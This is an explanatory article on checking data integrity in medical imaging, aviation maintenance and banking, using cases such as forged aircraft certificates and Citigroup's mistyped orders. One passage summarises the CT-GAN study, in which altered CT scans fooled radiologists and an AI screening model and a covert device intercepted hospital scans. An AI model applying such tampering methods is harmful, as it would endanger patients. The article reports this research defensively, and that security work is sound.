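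Strict limits can also leave many patients without a result. Ye, Peng and Kamishima (2026), in *VLM-Assisted Routing and HU-Traceable DICOM Adaptation for Lumbar CT HU Measurement*, tested a program that measures bone density in the lower spine. When they fed it 20 CT scans directly, it produced a measurement for only five. They then added a model that judged whether each scan covered the lower spine, and software with fixed rules that cropped and turned the images while keeping the slope and intercept. With these additions, the program produced measurements for 12 scans. When no slice was good enough, it recorded a failure and gave no number. The test was small and used scans from one manufacturer, but it shows that some refusals come from a format that software can safely adapt.

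### Wrong labels and automated label checkers

Labels for the side of the body, the view and the body part should be checked separately because routers and algorithms rely on them. At Georgetown University, up to half of the 500,000 X-ray examinations each year had no properly coded left or right label, and a small fraction had the wrong one, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Filice and Frantz, two doctors there, trained a program to find the lead "L" and "R" markers that technologists place beside the patient. It was right for 99.7% of 292 test images. However, if the technologist used the wrong marker, the program would report the wrong side.

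Li and colleagues found that 46,512 of Emory's X-ray images, or 1.87%, were side views labelled as front views. Another 16% had been processed to enhance contrast, but their headers did not distinguish them from other images. Software classified the images, so these counts include any errors it made.

Newer checkers cover more labels. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Automatic label checking* (2025) reports on two programs. One identifies the body part with 98.5% accuracy. The other identifies the view of a chest X-ray with 98.5% accuracy and its rotation with 99.3%.

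Whether a checker is accurate enough depends on how common the errors are. If it correctly judges 98.5% of both right and wrong labels, and 1.87% of 10,000 labels are wrong, it will flag about 184 of the 187 wrong labels and about 147 right ones. More than half of the warnings will be real, and reviewing them all is a manageable amount of work. For a much rarer error, such as a scan filed under the wrong patient, nearly all the warnings would be false.

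### What reports to the US regulator show

Researchers examined 266 reports of safety problems with 25 medical devices that use machine learning. Manufacturers, hospitals and patients sent the reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between January 2015 and October 2021. Two investigators independently classified each report by its main cause and consequence, and a third helped settle disagreements. The most common main cause was a problem with the data going into the device, in 218 reports (82%). Errors in the algorithm or other software faults accounted for 11%.

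In 203 of the 218 cases that make up the 82%, the device captured no data at all, usually because a machine had broken down or stopped during a scan. The other 15 involved data that was present but faulty, such as images with parts cut off. Mammography accounted for 184 of the 266 reports (69%), all concerning one device. Of the remaining 82 reports, at least 34 (41%) concerned data input, so input problems were common outside mammography too. But the reports provide little evidence of how often an algorithm receives an intact scan of the wrong patient.

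Only 18 reports involved mistakes in how people used the devices, but 10 of these described harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 reports of device problems. Harm was therefore 4.2 times as likely in reports of use mistakes (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). In one case, a staff member working from home on a small laptop accidentally moved the target area for radiotherapy. The later review missed the change, and the machine treated the wrong place. Software could have caught the change by comparing the approved target with the original.

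Later studies have not filled the gap. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 943 FDA reports from 2010 to 2023 and found that more than 98% concerned fewer than five devices. None of the reports included the location of the event, and 73% did not record whether the reporter was a health professional. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices. The most common problems among the recalled devices were with usage (12 devices), software (11) and output (10). A wrong scan could fall into any of these categories, so a hospital that wants to know its own rate of wrong scans has to count them itself.

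### DICOM signatures and Clunie's objection

DICOM has included digital signatures for many years. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024), from the trade association that publishes the standard, describes a signature that a scanner can add when it creates an image. The signature is optional, but if a manufacturer includes it, it must cover the pixels, the study and series identifiers and details of the equipment, among other fields. The required fields don't include the patient's name or number, although a manufacturer can add them. If only the required fields are signed, someone could replace the patient's name and the signature would still verify.

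NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026) also defines an authorisation signature for a technician or doctor who has identified themselves with a login or smart card. Systems that follow the standard's rules for secure use check signatures "wherever possible". Permitted changes of format, such as trimming spaces, can invalidate a signature. Before forwarding an image, these systems therefore remove any signature that may have been invalidated and re-sign the fields they were able to verify. As a result, the final recipient may have to trust the hospital's forwarding software as well as the scanner. The base rules for signatures use RSA and still permit the outdated hash functions MD5 and SHA-1.

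Hospitals seldom use any of this. David Clunie, who edits the standard, calls hashes, signatures and other integrity checks "unusual, unnecessary, expensive" in his slides, *Medical Image Integrity Issues*. He writes that in practice people usually consider reliable transport and storage sufficient. This is reasonable for accidents, because networks and disks already use checksums against random damage, and a signature would not stop a technologist from selecting the wrong patient. Signing would also require the hospital to manage a key for every scanner and to decide what to do each time a signature fails.

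The argument is weaker when someone alters a scan on purpose. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, built software that cuts a small block out of a CT scan, uses a neural network to add or remove signs of lung cancer, and pastes the block back. Three radiologists read 70 altered and 30 genuine scans. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of patients when the software had added it, and declared 94% of patients healthy when the software had removed it. After learning of the attack, they still misjudged 60% of the added cancers and 87% of the removed ones. An AI screening model was wrong about every altered scan. In a covert test at a working hospital, the team also connected a small device to a CT scanner and used it to intercept and change scans on the hospital's network.

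Radiologists have trouble with wholly artificial images too. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* describes a 2025 experiment in which 17 radiologists identified 41% of artificial chest X-rays without a warning and 75% with one.

Transport may not always be reliable. In 2026, Yaben and colleagues found 3,979 DICOM services that anyone on the internet could contact without encryption or a login. Of these, 1,551 had known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. An outsider could add false scans to a service that does not restrict who may store files. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try to store or read scans, so they don't know how many services would have allowed it.

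Detection software is improving, and *HexMIL* (2026) describes a program designed to recognise altered CT scans even when they come from image generators it was not trained on. But detectors must keep up with each new generator, whereas a signature made in the scanner would expose any later change to the signed data, however realistic the altered image.

Clunie is probably right that signing every image would prevent few of the errors hospitals see now. None of these studies reports a criminal altering a real patient's scan. Encrypted connections that verify both machines' identities would close the most obvious gap at lower cost, and a hash taken when the scan enters the archive would reveal later changes there. The case for scanner signatures is stronger when a scan passes between organisations, or when someone could gain from a false one, as in an insurance claim or a drug trial.

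### Wrong codes in a heart-risk calculator

Records without images can fail in the same way. British family doctors use a formula called QRISK2 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke and decide whether to offer drugs such as statins. The company TPP built it into SystmOne, its patient record system. The calculator required medical history in Read 2 codes, but SystmOne stored it in CTV3 codes, so TPP's software had to translate between them.

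Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reported that some codes were missing and others were wrongly translated. The error affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients at about 2,600 practices, in some cases as far back as 2009. The regulator, the MHRA, said scores might have been too high or too low but the overall risk to patients was low. TPP said most of the differences were too small to change anyone's treatment.

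NHS England's *Enhanced service specification (TPP) QRISK2 patient assessment programme* (2017) states that TPP identified the error in April 2016 and fixed it that June. Practices then had to review the affected patients' records and could claim £6.50 per patient, funded by TPP. The work continued into 2017.

The formula was correct. A doctor who cleared the form and typed in the patient's history got an unaffected score, according to guidance published by the doctors' magazine Pulse, and the online version of the calculator was also correct. A valid code with the wrong meaning would have passed both a format check and a hash comparison. TPP could have found the error by entering details by hand for a sample of patients with varied histories and comparing those scores with the ones SystmOne filled in automatically.

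## Aviation maintenance: checking that parts and records are genuine

The evidence on altered medical scans comes mostly from experiments, but aviation has had a real case of fraud, in which AOG Technics earned millions of pounds from forged aircraft paperwork. Maintenance organisations therefore have to guard against fraud as well as mistakes. They rely heavily on records, because a mechanic can't tell by looking at a turbine disc how many flights it has made or which alloy it contains.

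The decision to fit a part depends on the part's identity and history, the aircraft's *configuration* (its exact parts, modifications and software), and the revision of the maintenance manual that applies to that aircraft.

A genuine part can still be the wrong one. In June 1990 a windscreen blew out of a British Airways BAC One-Eleven as it climbed over England, and the escaping air pulled the captain halfway out. He survived. Investigators found that 84 of the 90 bolts holding the windscreen were too narrow. A maintenance manager had matched them by eye to the old bolts instead of looking up the part number.

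### The release certificate

An approved organisation that makes or repairs a part can issue a *release certificate* for it. The US version is Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Form 8130-3, and the EU version is European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) Form 1. Their layouts are nearly the same. A 2025 FAA order explains how to fill in each block of the US form for newly made parts.

| Block | Entry | What the recipient can compare it with |
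|---|---|---|
| 3 | Unique tracking number | The copy that the issuer keeps |
| 4 | Name and address of the organisation | The regulator's list of approved organisations |
| 5 | Customer's order, contract or invoice number | The recipient's own order |
| 7–10 | Description, part number, quantity and serial number | The markings on the part, and a count |
| 11 | Status, such as "NEW" or "USED" | The part's visible condition |
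| 12 | Remarks, such as a batch number | The markings on the part or its packaging |
| 13a–13e | Statement that the part matches its approved design and is safe to operate, with signature, authorisation number, name and date | The issuer's records |
| 14a–14e | Release after maintenance | The repair organisation's work records |

The issuer may add a watermark, hologram or QR code, but these cannot replace any of the required entries. A signed form does not approve the part for a particular aircraft, so the installer has to establish that separately.

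Copying certificates is a normal part of the parts trade. Suppose a manufacturer ships 500 bolts with one certificate, and a distributor sells 100 of them to an airline. The distributor copies the certificate and adds the number of bolts in this shipment, a new tracking number and its own contact details. The airline can split its 100 bolts again in the same way. The FAA's order allows this until the original quantity runs out, but buyers can't see how many bolts the others received. A dishonest distributor could therefore use one genuine certificate to sell thousands of bolts. The manufacturer could confirm that it shipped 500 and to whom, but might not know about the later sales.

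### Receiving inspection and the history of a part

When a delivery arrives, an inspector compares the numbers on the part with the certificate and the purchase order. They count the items, look for damage and check the expiry date of anything that ages in storage, such as rubber seals. If something does not match, the part should go into a locked quarantine area until someone resolves the problem.

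This procedure catches many honest mistakes, such as a warehouse worker packing the wrong part. It is much weaker against a forger, who can write the certificate to match whatever is in the box.

*Life-limited parts* need a record of use as well as a certificate. Mechanics must remove these parts, which include many of the rotating discs in an engine, after a fixed number of hours or *cycles*. A cycle is usually one flight. US rules require an aircraft's operator to keep a record of how much of its life each of these parts has used, and buyers commonly ask for the full history back to manufacture.

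Suppose a disc has a limit of 20,000 cycles and has served three airlines, for 8,200, 6,700 and 3,900 cycles. It has made 18,800 cycles and has 1,200 left. If a seller leaves out the second airline's records, the total falls to 12,100 and the disc appears to have 7,900 cycles left, even though each remaining document could be genuine. The buyer can find the gap by comparing the date and cycle count at each removal with those at the next installation. The first airline removed the disc at 8,200 cycles, so the next record should start at 8,200. If it starts at 14,900 instead, the records for 6,700 cycles are missing.

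Under US rules, the record of a repair must include a description of the work, its completion date, and the signature and certificate number of the person who approved it. An inspector can then ask that person or their employer whether the work was done.

### How AOG Technics' forgeries got through

Jose Zamora ran AOG Technics from his home in Surrey and invented sales and quality managers, whose names appeared on emails and documents. Most of the parts were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used commercial aircraft engine. According to the Serious Fraud Office, AOG sold the parts with forged certificates for £6.9 million, about 90% of its revenue over four years. The parts averaged roughly £115 each. AOG sold many of them in bulk, according to *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence* (Broderick, 2026).

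In mid-2023, a technician at TAP Air Portugal doubted that a supposedly new CFM56 engine part matched its paperwork. TAP contacted Safran, the supposed issuer of the part's certificate, and GE Aerospace, which co-owns the engine's manufacturer with Safran. The two companies confirmed that the certificate was fake and alerted the authorities.

Regulators in Britain, the United States and the EU then issued safety alerts, and airlines grounded aircraft to remove the parts. Estimated losses exceeded £39.3 million, over five times what AOG's customers had paid for them. Broderick reported that investigators had not linked any in-service incidents to the parts. Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025, and on 23 February 2026 Southwark Crown Court sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison.

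Airlines and repair shops had accepted the forged certificates for four and a half years, but when TAP asked Safran about one, Safran could identify it as a forgery by comparing it with its own records. The quality of a forgery matters much less when the buyer checks with the issuer. But TAP asked only because a technician was suspicious, and buyers who check only when they are suspicious may accept forgeries for years.

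Random checks would have been an easy alternative. If 90% of a supplier's certificates are false, a customer who checks two at random with the issuer has a 99% chance of finding at least one forgery. Individual AOG customers may have received a smaller share, but even at 20%, 14 checks would give a 95% chance. Random checks are poor at finding rare forgeries. If one certificate in 1,000 is false, the customer needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance. Random checks are therefore good for finding a supplier that forges many certificates, but if a part's failure could bring down an aircraft, its certificate needs to be confirmed with the issuer.

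A buyer checking a certificate with its issuer should take the phone number or email address from the regulator's list or an earlier dealing, because a forger can put their own on the certificate. Zamora altered copies of genuine certificates, so a forgery could carry a real tracking number and pass if the issuer confirms only that the number exists. The buyer should therefore ask the issuer to send its own copy, then compare the part number, serial number, quantity and customer.

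### Digital release certificates

In February 2024, after the AOG case, companies in the industry formed the Aviation Supply Chain Integrity Coalition. That October it made 13 recommendations, including wider use of digital release certificates.

A year later Boeing sent Southwest Airlines a newly serviced main battery for a 737, the first part to travel with a digital Form 8130-3. The certificate went from Boeing's service centre in Davie, Florida, to Southwest in Dallas through a platform run by Aeroxchange, according to Aviation Week's *First Electronic 8130-3 Issued, Marking Digital Records Milestone*. Suppliers can use the platform to write and send certificates and to display them in a familiar format such as a PDF.

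The certificate carries a digital signature, which Southwest could use to check who had signed it and whether anyone had changed it since. The signature cannot establish the "authenticity and airworthiness of the component", which Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Boeing, Southwest Airlines, and Aeroxchange complete first digital FAA 8130-3 parts shipment* reports that Southwest verified electronically. The battery's airworthiness depended on the work in Florida. A valid certificate could also arrive with a different battery, so an inspector still has to compare the serial number on the battery with the one on the certificate. Bolts often have no serial numbers, which makes them harder to match to their certificates.

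Signed files are also easy to copy, and every copy passes the signature check. Someone could send the same valid certificate with two batteries bearing the same serial number. The customers would need a shared record of which serial numbers had arrived, and where, to notice the duplicate.

Boeing (2025) overstates the benefit when it says the shipment improves security "by preventing unapproved spare parts from entering the aerospace aftermarket", because a forger can still send a paper certificate to any customer that accepts one. Aeroxchange's chief executive told Aviation Week that the digital system will "co-exist" with paper during the transition. An airline would be better protected if it required digital certificates from every supplier that can issue them, and called the issuer whenever one of those suppliers sent a paper certificate.

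Adoption is hard to measure because people use "electronic" and "digital" loosely. *Adopting Aircraft Electronic Records* (2024), from the airlines' trade association IATA, reports on a 2023 survey about electronic certificates, not counting scans of paper ones. About 28% of airlines and other aircraft operators used them at least sometimes, as did 40% of repair organisations. But Aviation Week called the 2025 battery shipment the first with a digital release certificate of any kind. Some respondents were probably counting electronic documents that did not meet the later standard.

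Broderick's *Supply Chain Integrity Effort Paying Dividends, Group Says* covers the progress report that the coalition published on 25 September 2025. According to GE Aerospace, 70% of respondents to the coalition's survey had taken action to move towards digital certificates and other digital verification tools, and the other 30% intended to. "Taken action" could mean attending a meeting or buying software, so these figures are a poor measure of how many parts arrive with a signed file. When the battery shipped a few weeks later, Boeing still described its own project as a pilot. It planned to add wheels and brakes at Davie and then extend the system to its eight other service centres, each of which needed FAA approval first.

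### The right manual for the right aircraft

A mechanic with a genuine part can still follow the wrong instructions. Manufacturers revise their maintenance manuals regularly and issue temporary revisions in between. Each task in the manual has an *effectivity*, a statement of which aircraft it applies to, often given as a range of serial numbers. Two aircraft of the same model may need different instructions because only one has had a certain modification.

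US rules require mechanics to use the manufacturer's current manual or another method the FAA accepts. In practice, mechanics identify the aircraft by its registration or serial number, look up its modifications and find the version of the task that applies to that aircraft. They then compare the manual's revision number with the manufacturer's list of current revisions. They also check for temporary revisions and *airworthiness directives*, which are legally binding safety orders from the regulator.

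Printed pages commonly go out of date before they are used. A mechanic may print a task on Monday and use it on Thursday, even though a revision on Wednesday changed how tight a bolt should be. The page is still genuine and written for the right aircraft, so the only way to find the problem is to check it against a current list of revisions. Some organisations print an expiry date on each page or require the mechanic to discard it at the end of the shift.

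### Checking aircraft software

Software on a modern airliner has part numbers too. A *software load* is the package that a mechanic installs on one of the aircraft's computers. It typically includes a header file that lists the load's part number, the files in the load, the hardware it is meant for and its cyclic redundancy check (CRC) values.

The mechanic first compares the software load's part number with the list approved for that aircraft. During installation, the aircraft's computer checks that the load is meant for its hardware, recalculates the CRCs from the data it received and rejects the load if they differ from the original values. Afterwards, the mechanic reads the installed part number from a cockpit or maintenance display and checks it against the approved list again.

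The part number and the CRC detect different faults. A damaged copy of the right software has the right part number but should fail the CRC. An undamaged old version passes the CRC and may also pass the hardware check, so it has to be caught by comparing its part number with the approved list. Neither the part number nor the CRC stops deliberate tampering, so the makers of some newer aircraft also use digital signatures.

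A longer CRC misses less damage, but how much protection a system needs depends on what the data is used for. In a report for the FAA, *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms to Ensure Critical Data*, Koopman, Driscoll and Hall (2015) proposed a method for matching the design of a CRC or checksum to aviation's integrity requirements.

### Error tolerances for aeronautical data

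Aviation once had unusually precise requirements of this kind. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards for the data that countries publish about airports, routes and obstacles. It classifies the data by what could happen if someone used a corrupted value. Until November 2013, it also set a numerical limit for each class. *Adoption of Amendment 37 to Annex 15* (2013) removed these limits.

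| Class | Chance that using corrupted data would put a flight at severe risk of catastrophe | Tolerated rate of corruption before November 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | High | 1 in 100 million (1 × 10⁻⁸) |
| Essential | Low | 1 in 100,000 (1 × 10⁻⁵) |
| Routine | Very low | 1 in 1,000 (1 × 10⁻³) |

The position of a runway's threshold, where the part available for landing begins, is critical data. An EASA catalogue classes magnetic variation, the angle between true and magnetic north, as essential, and an airport's general reference point as routine. It sets accuracy separately, at 1 degree for magnetic variation and 30 metres for the reference point. A position surveyed to within 30 metres can still be corrupted later.

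An engineer can use a numerical limit to work out whether a check is strong enough. Suppose one transfer in 1,000 badly scrambles the data. A 16-bit CRC misses about one scrambled file in 65,536, so about one transfer in 66 million delivers bad data unnoticed, which narrowly fails the old limit for critical data. A 32-bit CRC lowers that to about one transfer in 4.3 trillion, which easily meets the limit. The 2013 amendment kept a requirement for a 32-bit CRC on electronic data sets of every class.

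But the limit applied to the whole process from the survey onwards, and a CRC does not catch typing mistakes made before software calculates it. Such a low error rate is also very hard to demonstrate for manual work. An auditor would have to check about 300 million items and find no errors to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 100 million.

ICAO's current standard keeps the three classes but specifies procedures instead of numbers. For routine data, organisations must avoid corruption during processing. For essential data, they must prevent corruption at every stage and add measures against possible risks. Critical data needs further processes to reduce the risk of errors. The rules are now easier to apply to manual work, but they no longer specify how much undetected corruption is acceptable.

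The standard also requires data to have a limited validity period. Out-of-date data is therefore easier to detect than an old manual page, because software can compare the validity dates with today's date without finding the latest list of revisions.

### Language-model assistants for troubleshooting

Some companies are exploring language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to help mechanics diagnose faults. The Lufthansa Group described its investigation of one such assistant at an EASA conference in August 2025 (EASA, 2025). Lufthansa was working with the agency under a contract to explore new technology.

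An assistant of this kind typically takes a fault code or a description of the problem and searches manuals and past repair records for relevant passages. A language model then uses those passages to suggest what to test next. Its advice therefore depends on the checks that a mechanic would make before opening the manual.

The search step can rank an obsolete manual revision first, because many search tools rank passages by how closely their meaning matches the question. Two revisions of the same task may differ only in one number, so they rank almost equally. The same thing happens with versions of a task for aircraft with different modifications. If the software cuts the manual into short passages, the model may receive the instructions without the effectivity statement, which may be at the top of the task.

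Ordinary software can prevent much of this before the search begins by using the aircraft's registration to look up its configuration and removing every task that is out of date or does not apply. But if a mechanic replaced a computer last night and nobody has updated the configuration record, the software will select instructions for the old computer. For faults that involve software, the assistant should use the part number read from the aircraft itself.

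Past repair records need a separate check. A mechanic may have cleared the same fault on another aircraft by replacing a valve, but that aircraft may have had a different type of valve, or the fault may have returned a week later. The assistant should show the aircraft and date for each repair it relies on, and software should check whether the suggested part number is approved for the current aircraft.

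Before doing the work, the mechanic should open the task in the airline's controlled copy of the manual and compare its number, revision and effectivity with those the assistant used. This takes little time and catches a wrong passage even when the advice sounds sensible. It doesn't catch a relevant task that the assistant left out, because the mechanic has nothing to look up. The airline can test for omissions by giving the assistant faults its engineers have already solved and checking whether the search finds every task the engineers needed.

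## Finance: checking that figures are complete, current and traceable

Most of a bank's figures exist in more than one place, so the bank can compare the copies every day, much as an airline can compare a doubtful certificate with the manufacturer's copy. For example, a loan appears in the lending department's records, in the bank's accounts and in the system that estimates its risk. If the copies disagree, at least one is wrong. But a large bank has millions of such figures, and its computers can send an order to the market before anyone has looked at it.

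### Record counts, control totals and reconciliation

When one system sends a file of loans to another, it usually adds a *record count* and a *control total*, the sum of a column such as the loan amounts. The receiving software recalculates both and rejects the file if either differs. This catches files that lost records on the way. As with a keyed hash, yesterday's file would pass again today, so the software also needs to reject any file it has already processed.

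The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for supervising banks, defines reconciliation as "comparing items or outcomes and explaining the differences". For example, a bank might compare five loans in its ledger, the main record of its accounts, with the same loans in its risk system.

| Loan number | Ledger | Risk system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | £120,000 | £120,000 | 0 |
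| 102 | £85,000 | £240,000 | +£155,000 |
| 103 | £240,000 | £85,000 | −£155,000 |
| 104 | £60,000 | £60,000 | 0 |
| 105 | £95,000 | £95,000 | 0 |
| Total | £600,000 | £600,000 | 0 |

Both systems hold five loans totalling £600,000, so the count and the total agree, but somebody has swapped the amounts of loans 102 and 103 in one system. To find the error, the software has to match the loans by number and compare each pair of amounts.

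The swap matters even though the bank's total lending is correct. Suppose borrower 102 has a 1% chance of default, borrower 103 has a 10% chance, and the bank would lose the whole loan if either defaulted. The expected loss on the two loans is 1% of £85,000 plus 10% of £240,000, or £24,850. With the amounts swapped, the calculated loss is £10,900.

Matching every loan still won't find an error that both systems share. If a clerk entered an £850,000 loan in the ledger as £85,000 and the risk system copied that figure from the ledger, the two would agree. The bank could find the mistake by comparing the ledger with the amount it paid out or with the signed loan agreement.

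Some differences are harmless because they come only from timing. A repayment made late on 31 March may reach one system that evening and the other the next morning. Staff with hundreds of differences to clear may be tempted to call them all timing differences, or to enter an adjustment that makes the totals agree. A real timing difference should disappear within a day or two, so a bank can track how long each difference has been open and investigate any that stay open longer.

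### Stale and implausible prices

Trading and risk systems take prices from exchanges and data companies. Software can reject a price that is too old and flag one that has not moved for several days, has jumped since yesterday or differs from a second source. All of these tests produce false alarms. A rarely traded bond may have the same price all week, and a share price may halve overnight because the company has split each share into two. Even a rule that prices must be positive would have failed on 20 April 2020, when a US oil futures contract ended the day at minus $37.63 a barrel. Holding a suspicious price for a person to check is therefore usually better than deleting it automatically.

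The bank also has to decide what happens when a price is missing. If the software reuses yesterday's price, the data looks complete but is out of date. If it inserts a placeholder such as zero, later calculations may use it as a real price. Stopping any calculation that needs the missing price is safer, although it can be inconvenient on a busy trading day.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a mistyped order got through at Citigroup's London business, partly because of a placeholder of this kind. A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order software accepted either a value in dollars or a number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the software created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

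The screen also had a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the price feed was unavailable and the software used −1 instead, so the field showed minus 58 million. The trader expected to see 58 million and went ahead, although other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

Banks set limits to stop such orders. A trader cannot override a *hard limit*, but can dismiss the warning from a *soft limit*. Citigroup's software listed 711 warnings in a window that showed 18 at a time, and the trader could dismiss them all without scrolling down. The desk had a soft limit of $100 million on the value of a whole order. The software couldn't calculate that value because market data was missing, and the warning about this was at the bottom of the list.

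The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's financial conduct regulator, gives the amounts that each later control stopped.

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard limits in the order software | Stopped $248 billion |
| Final confirmation window | Showed the remaining $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" |
| First checks in the trading system | Blocked seven orders, worth about $7 billion |
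| Checks during trading | Suspended orders worth $163 billion |
| The trader | Noticed the mistake and cancelled the remaining orders about 15 minutes after placing them |

By then the system had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade, and the two regulators fined it £61.6 million in total.

Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the value of a whole order, although its New York desk had used one since 2013. London did have a hard limit of $2 billion for each company's shares, but the 349 holdings averaged about $1.3 billion, so most of them passed. Another control suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far, but staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% at the start of the Covid pandemic and had not reviewed it since.

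Human monitoring did not help much. An employee covering for an absent team received 284 alerts about large orders and did not escalate them. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The trader found the error by opening a different system, which showed the desk's overall position. The balance should have been about $1.1 billion from the client's trade, but it was minus $800 million and falling quickly.

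The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately instead of following a trade through all of them. A test of the whole chain with the price feed switched off could have shown that one missing price affected both the value field and the soft limit.

### The $81 trillion credit and the second approver

Banks often require a second person to approve payments typed in by hand. In April 2024, this check failed at Citigroup, which credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee and the employee who checked the transaction both missed the error, according to CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*. A third employee found it 90 minutes after the bank processed the payment. Quartz reported that this employee had noticed a problem with the bank's account balances.

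Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left the bank. It told Fortune (2025) that there was "no impact to the bank or our client". The account of what went wrong comes from the Financial Times, which had seen internal documents, not from a regulator's investigation. The newspaper also reported that staff were using a backup screen whose amount field was pre-filled with 15 zeros that they had to delete.

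A second approver who looks only at what the first person typed is likely to make the same assumptions. The check is stronger if the second person retypes the amount from the customer's original instruction, without seeing the first entry, and software compares the two. This takes longer, so a bank might require it only for large amounts. The threshold would have to apply to the amount entered, because the intended payment in this case was tiny. A hard limit would also have worked, because $81 trillion was more than 30 times Citigroup's total assets.

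### JPMorgan's spreadsheet and data lineage

Some errors arise between a correct input and the model that uses it. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost money on a complex strategy for trading credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The losses grew from about $2 billion to more than $6 billion by the end of the year, according to the Federal Reserve's inspector general in *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes*.

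The bank measured the risk of these trades with a new model of *value at risk*, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. Staff ran the model by copying data from one spreadsheet to another. One spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but JPMorgan's task force report (2013) found that the spreadsheet divided by their sum.

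If a rate rises from 2% to 3%, the change is one percentage point. Dividing that by the average of the two rates, 2.5, gives a relative change of 40%, but dividing by their sum, 5, gives only 20%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so by dividing by the sum, the spreadsheet halved every relative change and made the market look less volatile than it was.

When JPMorgan returned to its older model in May 2012, its estimate of the trading unit's average value at risk for the first quarter rose from $67 million to $129 million. The spreadsheet error probably explains only part of that increase, because the two models differed in other ways. The error made the trades look safer while the bank still held them, though it didn't cause the losses. Someone could have found it by recalculating a few results by hand, but not by comparing the market rates with their source, because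 the rates were correct.

A checker needs to know what happened to the data behind a figure. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) defines *data lineage* as "the traceability of data from its origin to its final use". For a figure such as a bank's total lending to property companies, the lineage should record which systems supplied the loan data and when, what rules selected and converted it, and which amounts people changed by hand.

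A checker should follow this record in both directions. Tracing the reported total back to signed loan agreements will reveal amounts that no agreement supports, but it won't reveal loans that are missing from the total. To find those, the checker has to start with a sample of agreements and trace each one forward to the report.

### The Basel Committee's principles for risk data

In the financial crisis that began in 2007, many large banks could not quickly work out how much they stood to lose if another institution failed. In January 2013 the Basel Committee responded with a set of principles known by its document number, BCBS 239. Eleven apply to banks and three to supervisors.

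| Principle | What the bank should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Governance | Make the board responsible for risk data and have independent staff review it |
| 2. Data architecture and IT | Use consistent names and identifiers, and build systems that also work in a crisis |
| 3. Accuracy and integrity | Combine data mostly by software and reconcile it with its sources |
| 4. Completeness | Include every significant risk across the whole group |
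| 5. Timeliness | Produce current figures as fast as the type of risk requires |
| 6. Adaptability | Answer new questions, such as how much it has lent in one country |
| 7. Accuracy of reports | Reconcile reports with the data, test whether figures are plausible and explain errors |
| 8. Comprehensiveness | Cover all significant kinds of risk in its reports |
| 9. Clarity and usefulness | Write reports that their readers can understand and use |
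| 10. Frequency | Decide how often each report is needed, including in a crisis |
| 11. Distribution | Send reports to the right people and keep them confidential |

Under the third principle, controls on risk data should be as strong as those on accounting data. A bank that relies on spreadsheets needs consistent controls for them. The Basel Committee allows a bank to leave something out only in exceptional cases where the omission would not affect a decision.

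The largest banks were supposed to comply by January 2016. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) gives the latest count, based on assessments from June 2022. Only two of 31 banks fully complied with all the principles, and no principle had full compliance from every bank. Average ratings for timeliness and for the accuracy of reports had fallen since 2019, perhaps partly because some supervisors had begun to inspect more closely. Several banks still lacked complete data lineage.

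Other measures also show slow progress. The average rating, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose by only 0.03 between 2019 and 2022, according to an analysis by the accounting firm PwC reproduced by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. The Basel Committee gave no new count in January 2026, but wrote that lineage remained challenging and that banks were still at an early stage of using AI to combine risk data. In the euro area, the ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025), an annual review that covered 105 banks, found that "structural weaknesses persist" in how banks combine and report risk data.

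The figure of two in 31 is based on supervisors' ratings of the banks' systems and procedures, so it doesn't show how many of the other 29 banks' numbers are wrong. Most banks at least "largely" complied with each principle. The *Aggregated Data Quality Tables* (2026) from the ECB come closer to measuring errors. In each of the five quarters to the end of 2025, between 41% and 63% of the large banks the ECB supervises sent at least one report that failed a validation rule, but no more than about 0.05% of the rules failed. Validation rules find only impossible or inconsistent figures, so the true error rate may be higher. The two swapped loans, for example, would probably pass.

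### Checking a borrower's data at source

Lenders have traditionally asked applicants for payslips and bank statements. An applicant can edit these files or use software to generate false ones. The lender can check that the tax and take-home pay on a payslip add up to the gross pay, but a careful forger will get the arithmetic right. As with aircraft certificates, asking the issuer, here the employer or bank, is more reliable.

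In Britain and many other countries, lenders can do this through *open banking*. The applicant logs in to their bank and agrees to share their transactions, which the bank sends to the lender or a company working for it. In the United States, a mortgage applicant can sign a form allowing the tax authority to send the lender a summary of their tax return. Lenders can also confirm a job and salary through a payroll database or by calling the employer on a number that did not come from the applicant.

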